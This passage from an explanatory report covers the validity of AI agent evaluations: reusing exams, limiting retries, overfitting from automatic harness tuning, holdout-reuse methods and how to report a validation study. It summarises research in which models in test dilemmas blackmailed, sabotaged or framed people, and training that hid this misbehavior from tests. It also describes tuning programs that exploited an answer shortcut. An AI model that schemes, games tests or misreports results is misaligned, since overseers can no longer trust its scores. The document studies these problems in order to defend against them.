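Incidents after release come closest to what the company wants to predict, but they are hard to use to validate a score. Customers report only the failures they notice. The company also releases only agents that scored well, which narrows the range of scores. For example, if the score and the incident rate are normally distributed and have a correlation of magnitude 0.50 across all agents, the magnitude falls to about 0.33 among the better-scoring half.

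In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in the case studies used no benchmark and relied instead on comparisons between live versions, user feedback and monitoring. To check its score against this kind of evidence, a team has to record the score of every release and then have people use the same rules each time to grade a random sample of that release's conversations, including those with no complaint.

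## Using the exam again for the next release

A company usually releases an agent more than once. If the electricity company's agent fails its exam, the engineers will read the failed turns, fix what went wrong and run the same exam again. Those turns then belong to the development set, because the engineers used them to repair the agent. It's fine to use them this way, but the engineers need other turns to find out whether the repairs work elsewhere.

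### One agent, three releases

Suppose the company has three exams, A, B and C, each with 60 independent turns. The engineers run exam A on release 1, which fails six turns. They read the failures, write an instruction for each, and run exam A again on release 2, which passes every turn.

That result may mean little. Suppose the agent behaves consistently on any given trap, and each new instruction works only on the trap that prompted it. Release 2 then still fails about 10% of new turns, but it passes all 60 turns of exam A because the engineers added instructions for the six that release 1 failed, and release 1 had already passed the other 54.

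Release 2 fails five turns of exam B. This time the engineers find a common cause. The agent treats whatever a customer says as verified. They change the refund tool so that it checks the account itself. Release 3 passes exams A and B and fails one turn of exam C.

| Release | Exam | Failures in 60 turns | Unseen evidence about this release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | A | 0 | No |
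| 2 | B | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | A | 0 | No |
| 3 | B | 0 | No |
| 3 | C | 1 | Yes |

The three releases failed six, five and one turns on unseen exams, so the first round of repairs achieved little and the second probably achieved a lot. With one failure in 60 turns, the company can be 95% confident that release 3 fails fewer than 8% of turns like those in exam C. The old exams are still useful for checking that a repair has not broken something that used to work.

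An exam can sometimes be used again. Suppose the provider is about to retire the agent's model, and the company chose the replacement before anyone saw the results of exam C. The company would have built the same release 4 whatever those results were, so exam C is still a fair test of it.

### Retrying until the agent passes

Writing a new exam for every attempt prevents the agent from being fitted to old turns, but it doesn't stop a bad agent from passing by luck. An agent that fails 10% of turns passes a clean ten-turn exam 35% of the time. If the company gives it five fresh exams, it passes at least one of them

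1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 88%

of the time. The five exams contain 50 turns, in which this agent fails about five times on average, but a report that mentions only the clean exam hides those failures.

Longer exams have the same weakness. An agent that fails 5% of turns has a 5% chance of passing all 59 turns of an exam, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

The company can account for this by limiting the number of attempts in advance. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, it can accept a 1% risk on each, which takes 90 clean turns instead of 59. A good agent that fails 1% of turns would pass at least one of the five exams 93% of the time. If the company doesn't want to fix the number of attempts, it can halve the risk each time, accepting 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second and so on. The first exam then takes 72 clean turns, and each later one takes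 about 14 more than the one before.

Earlier failures count against the agent in the fifth attempt even if it is a different version from the one that failed the first. They don't measure the new version, but the calculation limits the chance that the company will release any unacceptable version, and five different bad agents have as many chances to pass by luck as one bad agent tested five times. A run that someone stops after the first failure also counts as an attempt.

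### Training on cases like the test

A team can fit an agent to a test without using any of the test's own cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes work at Anthropic on tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

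However, training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The researchers then tried very different training data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of these conversations did as well on the original tests as one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better on the audits. Judged only by the original tests, the two models would have seemed equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

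### Automatic tuning

Programs can now run the whole cycle of reading an agent's failures and repairing them. Some change only the prompt, while others rewrite the agent's *harness*, which in this research means the prompts, tools and code around the model, not a testing system such as Bousetouane's. These programs may go through dozens of versions, so they can use up a set of test tasks much faster than a team of engineers can.

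In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program tuned harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In one experiment the researchers tuned and tested on all the tasks. In another they tuned on 45, chose the best version on ten more and tested it on the remaining 34. These are the gains over the original harness, in percentage points:

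| Model | Tested on the tasks used for tuning | Tested on 34 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| Average | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the evidence is thin. The gain was small to begin with, and with 34 tasks run twice each, a change of 1.4 points is about one run out of 68. The experiment does show that the tuning produced no detectable benefit on new tasks.

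*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found bigger gaps. It used three tuning programs on mathematics, coding, creative and household tasks. Outside the household tasks, 15 combinations of model, program and benchmark improved significantly on the tasks used for tuning. The gain on unseen tasks was smaller in 13 of these and less than half as large in eight. In four, the tuned agent did worse on unseen tasks than the original agent.

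A tuned harness can fail on new tasks for mundane reasons. In *BOXBOX* (2026), a program spent 24 rounds revising the harness of an agent that makes software run faster. With the revised harness, the agent sped up the test programs by a factor of 1.28, compared with 1.44 with the original. One revision added a sensible check that blocked any submission without evidence of a real speedup. But the check relied on assumptions about where the code was stored. These were wrong for some test tasks, so submissions were blocked before their evidence was checked. *TextReg* (2026) describes a similar process in prompts, which grow longer as tuning adds rules for particular examples.

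Held-out tasks don't reveal every shortcut either. In the mathematics benchmark that Ding and colleagues used, 21 of the 35 multiple-choice tuning questions included an option saying that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right all 21 times, and all three tuning programs learned to choose it. The test questions had the same flaw. One tuned agent got all 53 test questions where this option was right, but only 22 of the other 71. The billing agent's exam would have a similar flaw if refusing were the right response to every trap, because a tuning program could then produce an agent that refuses everything. The exam should therefore include ordinary requests that the agent ought to fulfill.

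Other studies found that tuning helped on new tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports gains of up to 15.4 points on unseen tasks, with improvement in all seven benchmarks. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) chose prompts by their results on the training tasks and found no systematic overfitting on the test tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), tuning raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks whose topics were absent from the tuning data. The gain was smaller than on the tasks used to choose the prompt, as in Hu and Tang's experiments.

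### Remedies and their costs

A company can protect an exam in several ways, and most of them work better in combination:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on attempts | Passing through persistence | Longer exams, and some good agents run out of attempts |
| Results given only as pass or fail | Repairs aimed at particular exam turns | Engineers learn nothing about what to repair |
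| Retiring traps after use | Old failures counting as new evidence | The supply of traps runs down |
| An exam held by another team | Early looks and unrecorded attempts | Staff time and delay |
| New traps for each release | Agents fitted to known traps | Expert time, and releases become harder to compare |

One remedy is to tell the team only whether the release passed or failed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that short answers limit how far an analyst can fit later choices to the data. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the risk of a false result can grow by at most that factor.

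A release exam has even fewer histories because the team stops as soon as the agent passes. The only history that leads to a fifth attempt is four failed attempts in a row. The team can therefore use the same 90-turn exam for all five attempts and keep the total risk of passing an agent that fails 5% of turns to at most 5%, provided that it learns nothing about the exam except whether each attempt passed. If the team also learned the number of failed turns each time, four results could take any of 91⁴ combinations, or about 69 million, and this argument would no longer give a useful bound on the risk. The team would learn far more still by reading the transcripts.

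Engineers then have to use development turns to find the causes of failure. If they can't, the company may prefer to read the exam turns, learn what it can and pay for a new exam.

**Rotating and retiring traps.** The earlier division of the trap library gave the company 71 exam traps, enough for three exams of 20 or one of 59. If each exam were drawn at random from the whole pool, two exams of 20 would share five or six traps on average. The company should therefore draw without replacement, and move used traps to the development set once anyone has read their transcripts.

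*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests tuning programs and uses software to keep the development, validation and test tasks separate. A program can request up to 100 evaluations on the development tasks and another 100 on the validation tasks. It receives full transcripts for the development tasks but only an overall score for the validation tasks. The test tasks are not in its working environment, and a server runs them only after the program has named its final version. A company can copy this by having a separate team store the exam, run it and log every attempt. An instruction not to look in a shared folder gives much weaker protection, especially if an AI agent is doing the tuning.

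**New traps.** *VERSE* (2026) gets fresh tasks from a coding benchmark with monthly releases. It drew its tuning and validation tasks from releases up to February 2026, then tested on 108 tasks from March and 107 from July. Real customer conversations could similarly supply new cases for a billing agent. Because a new exam may be harder than the last one, the company has to run both on the new traps to compare two releases of the agent, which doubles the cost of that exam.

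### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Computer scientists have also designed methods that let people consult one exam set many times and still get trustworthy answers. These methods work by limiting how much each answer reveals about the set.

The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues is a program that controls an analyst's access to the exam set. When the analyst asks for an agent's failure rate, the program computes it on both the development set and the exam set. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the development figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the exam figure with some random noise added. The threshold is also slightly random, which makes it hard to work out the exam figure from repeated questions. After returning a fixed number of noisy exam figures, the program stops answering.

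The method comes from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person in the data. It guarantees that, with high probability, all the answers lie within a chosen distance of the true values until the budget runs out, even if the analyst bases each question on the previous answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the exam set, as long as few of them uncover a large difference between the two sets.

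Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on the mistake that Kassraian-Fard and colleagues demonstrated, in which an analyst uses the test cases to help choose features. With 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and purely random features, accuracy should have been 50%, but it measured over 63% on the ordinary holdout. When the analyst used the reusable holdout instead, the false result disappeared.

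*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) solves a narrower problem in prediction contests. Contestants submit many programs and see a public score each time, so they can fit their programs to the data behind the scores. The paper's method publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants therefore learn nothing from small chance differences, and their published scores can improve only a limited number of times before reaching a perfect score. The accuracy guarantee covers only the best score so far.

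Both guarantees require far more cases than an agent exam usually has. The following numbers come from the published theorems, for results within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The first row uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also appeared in the discussion of READY:

| Method | Cases for 10 versions | Cases for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh exam for each version | 3,000 | 530,000 |
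| The Ladder, with the best choice of margin | 26,000 | 43,000 |
| The reusable holdout, with the smallest budget | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 |

With ten versions of an agent, writing fresh exams takes much less work than using either method. The Ladder becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds or thousands of submissions, as in a public contest. It needs more data if one contestant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

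These are worst-case figures, and both methods worked with less data in their inventors' experiments. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points with their 10,000 holdout cases. That threshold would be useless for an agent with a 20% failure rate, 40 development turns and 20 exam turns, because the two measured rates would differ by more than four points about 70% of the time by chance alone. The program would soon use up its budget on noise.

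Reusing an exam can be harmless in practice. Blum and Hardt examined a contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored publicly on 3,600 cases, and found little overfitting. But the contestants saw only scores, whereas most teams decide what to repair by reading exam transcripts, and neither guarantee covers that. A team with a small exam can still borrow from the Ladder by telling its engineers only whether a new release is clearly better than the last one.

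### What to repeat after a change

Running a whole evaluation again after every change would be expensive, and it isn't always necessary. In READY, Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| What changed | Example | What READY requires |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions | A higher target, or a new estimate of how often human reviewers succeed | Recalculate from the existing results |
| The scoring | A new judge or a stricter definition of success | Rescore the saved transcripts if they contain everything the new rule needs; otherwise run those cases again |
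| The agent, its environment or the cases it will handle | A new model, tool or group of customers | Run the agent again as a new evaluation |

Rescoring saves money only if the company kept enough information. For example, the company might add a rule against claiming an action that never happened. A program can check every old session for this in minutes if the company saved the tool logs with the transcripts. With only the conversation, the company has to run the agent again.

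READY requires a new run only for "material" changes, which leaves the company to decide what is material. A new color for the chat window isn't, but a new sentence in the instructions usually is, even if the engineers meant it to affect only one situation. Software can catch forgotten changes by comparing a hash of the configuration with the one from the last evaluation, but it can't detect a provider updating the model behind an unchanged name.

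The three rules determine what work to repeat, but they don't cover whether the old exam cases are still unseen. READY has a separate rule that requires new held-out cases if the frozen policy changes after someone has looked at the exam results. This rule can conflict with the other three when the company raises its target. The three rules allow the company to recalculate the policy from existing records, but the new policy will probably send different cases to a person, and the company has already seen how the agent did on the exam. It can safely use the old records to plan the new policy and estimate its cost. To claim that the new policy qualifies, it needs new cases, unless it named both targets before the exam and allowed for testing two.

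## Reporting the split

If one company runs an exam once and another passes the same exam on its fifth attempt, readers can't tell the two results apart unless both companies publish their attempts. Most of the precautions against circular validation don't show in the final number either, so readers can credit them only if the company reports them.

Suppose the electricity company has run the study it planned earlier, with twelve versions of its billing agent, and publishes only one sentence about it: "We validated our readiness score on held-out tests, and it predicts failures with 86% accuracy." Readers can't tell from this whether the study was sound or whether the team shuffled turns from the same sessions and loosened the failure rule afterwards.

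### A complete report

The company could have published this instead:

| Item | The company's entry | What the single sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of splitting | Whole sessions, with related traps on the same side | Whether a mistake and its consequences ended up on opposite sides |
| Trap assignment | Random draw with a recorded seed: 40 of the 100 development traps and 20 of the 71 exam traps (12 from known families, 8 from two new ones) | Whether the exam traps were new, easy or only reworded |
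| Overlap checks | No shared files or 13-word runs. A person read the 30 most similar pairs and, before the exam, replaced one trap that reused a development trick | Whether the exam repeated old tricks in new stories |
| Size, per version | Development: 40 turns in 8 sessions. Exam: 20 turns in 4 sessions | How much of the result is noise |
| Freeze date | Plan sealed September 2, 2026; exam run September 7 to 9 | Whether the team fitted the score to the exam |
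| Failure rule | FAIL after one critical error or more than two ordinary errors | What counts as a failure |
| Earlier uses of the exam | None. One session rerun after the simulated database crashed, as the plan allowed | How many attempts came before this one |
| Judge | The same model, prompt and settings on both sides. A billing supervisor also labeled all 240 exam turns without seeing scores, verdicts or version names | Whether one judge's leniency affected both sides |
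| Raw results | Score, errors and outcome for every version | Whether one or two versions decide the result |

The raw results come next and cover three models, each tested with two drafts of the instructions and two refund tools. The old tool relies on what the customer says, and the new one checks the account.

| Version | Model | Instructions | Refund tool | Score | Ordinary errors | Critical errors | Exam |
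|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First draft | Old | 48 | 6 | 1 | FAIL |
| 2 | A | Second draft | Old | 71 | 4 | 0 | FAIL |
| 3 | A | First draft | New | 83 | 1 | 0 | PASS |
| 4 | A | Second draft | New | 88 | 0 | 0 | PASS |
| 5 | B | First draft | Old | 62 | 5 | 1 | FAIL |
| 6 | B | Second draft | Old | 76 | 2 | 0 | PASS |
| 7 | B | First draft | New | 84 | 1 | 1 | FAIL |
| 8 | B | Second draft | New | 91 | 1 | 0 | PASS |
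| 9 | C | First draft | Old | 0 (66 before a hard block) | 4 | 2 | FAIL |
| 10 | C | Second draft | Old | 79 | 3 | 0 | FAIL |
| 11 | C | First draft | New | 78 | 2 | 0 | PASS |
| 12 | C | Second draft | New | 93 | 0 | 0 | PASS |

Six versions failed and six passed, which makes 36 pairs of one failed and one passing version. The score ranks 31 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.86. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a rough 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, which lies above 0.5, as the plan required. The five misranked pairs all involve two failed versions, version 7, which scored higher than three passing versions, and version 10, which scored higher than two.

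The "86% accuracy" in the company's sentence was this AUC under the wrong name. At the release threshold of 80, the score and the exam agree on nine of the twelve versions, or 75%:

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 or above (release) | 1 | 4 |
| Score below 80 (stop) | 5 | 2 |

The company should report the two kinds of error separately because they have different consequences. Version 7 would have reached customers, whereas versions 6 and 11 would only have gone back to the engineers unnecessarily. One failure among five released versions is 20%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 72%, so the study is only a weak test of the threshold.

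The baseline predictors are less flattering to the score:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 |
| Draft of the instructions | 0.67 |
| Refund tool | 0.83 |
| Readiness score | 0.86 |

Knowing which refund tool a version uses predicts its exam result almost as well as the score does after 40 turns of testing. In ten of the 36 pairs, both versions use the same tool, and the score ranks seven of those ten pairs correctly. The study is therefore weak evidence that the score can help the company once it has settled on the new tool and is revising only the instructions.

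The error counts show how close each verdict was. Version 10 failed by a single ordinary error. The supervisor agreed with the judge on 226 of the 240 exam turns but found only two errors in version 10. By that count version 10 would have passed, and the AUC would be 31/35, or 0.89. Readers can also see that the hard block on version 9 didn't produce the result, because a score of 66 is still lower than that of every version that passed.

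The twelve versions made 17 errors in 144 turns with known trap families (12%) and 17 in 96 turns with new ones (18%), though the new families may be harder.

These results do not qualify version 12 for release, because its failure rate could still be 14% or more even though it made no errors in 20 turns from only four sessions.

If the company has room for only two sentences, it could write: "On new test sessions, our score correctly ranked 31 of 36 pairs of failing and passing versions (AUC 0.86, 95% interval 0.64 to 1.00). Ranking the versions only by which refund tool they used gave an AUC of 0.83."

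Bousetouane's study of the ProofAgent Index meets part of this standard. It reports the turns on each side and every score and outcome, which readers need in order to notice the mismatched ablation figures. It does not report how many failures an agent was allowed, how the traps were assigned, when the formula was fixed or how often the fallback judge took over. It also leaves out the exam error counts, so readers can't tell which of the eight failures were narrow.

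Bousetouane's software reports a blocked agent's score both before the cap (the "gauge") and after it (the "gate"). Once a block applies, the gate score stays the same, so only the gauge can show whether later versions are improving.

### Publishing without exposing the exam

The company can publish all of this without revealing any of the exam traps. Publishing trap families and counts is mostly harmless, but the company should keep the names of the held-out families secret until the exam is over. If engineers learn beforehand that the exam will include verbal abuse and policy drift, they can prepare for both.

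Readers also need a few sample traps to judge how hard and realistic the exam is. The company should draw them at random from the exam pool and then retire them. If it picks them by hand, it will be tempted to choose the most impressive ones.

Error counts need more care, because engineers can learn much more from them than from a pass or fail result. If the company plans to use the same exam again, it should give the counts to an outside reader and publish them only when it retires the exam.

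A hash can show that the exam hasn't changed since a given date. The company adds a long random string to each trap file, computes a hash of each file and publishes the list of hashes before the first run. When it retires a trap, it publishes the file with its random string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the list, while the other traps stay hidden. This exam draws on a public library, so without the random strings someone could hash all 183 bundled traps and see which ones match.

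The hashes don't prove that the company ran those traps, or that no engineer had read them. The company could also seal ten exams and report only the one its agent passed. A public, numbered list of every exam it seals would make that harder, since a reader could ask about the other nine.

An outside auditor can check what the hashes can't verify, but needs the traps from both sides of the split, the transcripts, the judge's verdicts and the log of runs. With these, the auditor can look for repeated tricks, count the attempts, regrade some sessions and recompute the AUC. The auditor still depends on the company for a complete log, which is a reason to have someone outside the team run the exam.

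It is stronger still for an outside body to supply the test data, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in its AI Technology Evaluation. The program is voluntary and gives models "blind data" not meant for training, according to Defense One (2026). It began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet test a billing agent.

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) points out, however, that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize or build on. The company can limit this problem by keeping only the traps and transcripts private and publishing the scoring code, the failure rule and the judge's general instructions, as long as these don't quote any exam trap.

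### READY's evidence record

A company can write most of such a report from its files if it records the right things during testing. READY, Chatrath and colleagues' system for qualifying agents, has a fixed format for these records. The record for each case includes whether the agent succeeded, the signal used to decide whether a person should check the answer, the cost, and any diagnostic measurements. It also identifies the case and its *sampling unit*, the level at which results are independent. If several cases come from one patient, for instance, the patient is the sampling unit.

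The record also has a *lineage*, which lists the version of everything that produced the result, including the agent, its environment, the evaluator and the definition of success. Chatrath and colleagues pin these versions with commit hashes (which identify an exact state of the source code), random seeds and digests of the software images. A separate field marks each case as development or held-out. A correction creates a new record, so nobody can quietly change the basis of an earlier claim.

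The *deployment profile*, the document that states what the agent qualified for, contains the reliability target, the assumed success rate of human reviewers and the cost of review. The record leaves these out, so a hospital that doubts the assumed 90% success rate can substitute its own figure without changing the measurements.

READY also calls for a reviewer independent of whoever contributed the evaluation. The reviewer checks that the cases represent real work and that the evaluator reproduces known success labels within a tolerance registered in advance. Trial runs must be repeatable and give the agent no access to hidden answers. Nobody may have used held-out cases to choose the policy. The reviewer's verdicts are stored with the lineage.

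Chatrath and colleagues' study shows why a report should state the unit of splitting. They split the cases at random, and the halves were similar, with 172 "yes" answers in development and 180 in the exam. But each of the 25 clinical questions has 30 cases, so almost certainly every question appeared in both halves. The exam therefore tested new cases of the same questions, and the results may not hold for a new question.

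### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on splitting is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents and adversarial tests, but the network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

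The guidance recommends three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls tuning on the final evaluation items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to bring out a model's abilities. The percentages are only a starting point, and according to a footnote, the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The size of the final set matters too. If the electricity company reserved 20% of its 60 turns, the final set would have 12 turns, and an agent that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of 22%.

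Neither this guidance nor READY covers the whole list:

| Item | International Network | READY |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of splitting | Items; no rule about sessions | Sampling unit identified for each case |
| Assignment | Documented, with reasons | Seed recorded |
| Overlap checks | Sets must be disjoint; no search for near-duplicates | Reviewer checks that held-out cases played no part in choosing the policy; no search for near-duplicates |
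| Size | Suggested shares, and a power analysis where possible | Can be counted from the records |
| Freeze date | Final run only after tuning; no date required | Policy frozen before the exam; no date required |
| Failure rule | Scoring criteria and aggregation documented | Definition of success fixed and versioned |
| Earlier uses | Each run's log labeled by purpose; no count required | New cases required after a change; no count required |
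| Judge | Judge's logs kept, and a sample checked against people | Evaluator versioned and validated |
| Raw results | Full logs kept; publication not required | One record per case |

The missing count of earlier uses is the most serious gap, because a company can follow every other item and still pass by repeating the test until it succeeds. The network's labels would let an auditor count the final runs if the company kept the logs of the failed ones.

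The network's guidance builds on AI 800-2, a NIST draft for people who run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. One of the draft's three sections covers analyzing and reporting results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for the information that should accompany a published result, based on a review of 52 papers. The format covers splits, held-out sets and contamination. Commitments made before a run go in linked documents such as preregistrations, so a reader would have to look there for the date a team froze its score.

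Reuel and colleagues also applied their cards to about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was usually no second measurement to compare.

Agent benchmarks may be documented less fully than conventional ones. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, testing software, model settings, cost and kinds of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on conventional benchmarks averaged 0.66. Ghaderi did the scoring alone in one pass, so the figures are rough. None of the five categories covers earlier uses of a test set, so a paper could get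 full marks without reporting those uses.

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST demonstrates a regression method that estimates generalized accuracy and the difficulty of each question. The electricity company's report should make the same distinction, because all twelve versions faced the same 20 exam traps. Its interval of 0.64 to 1.00 reflects how much the AUC might vary with other versions, but not with other traps.
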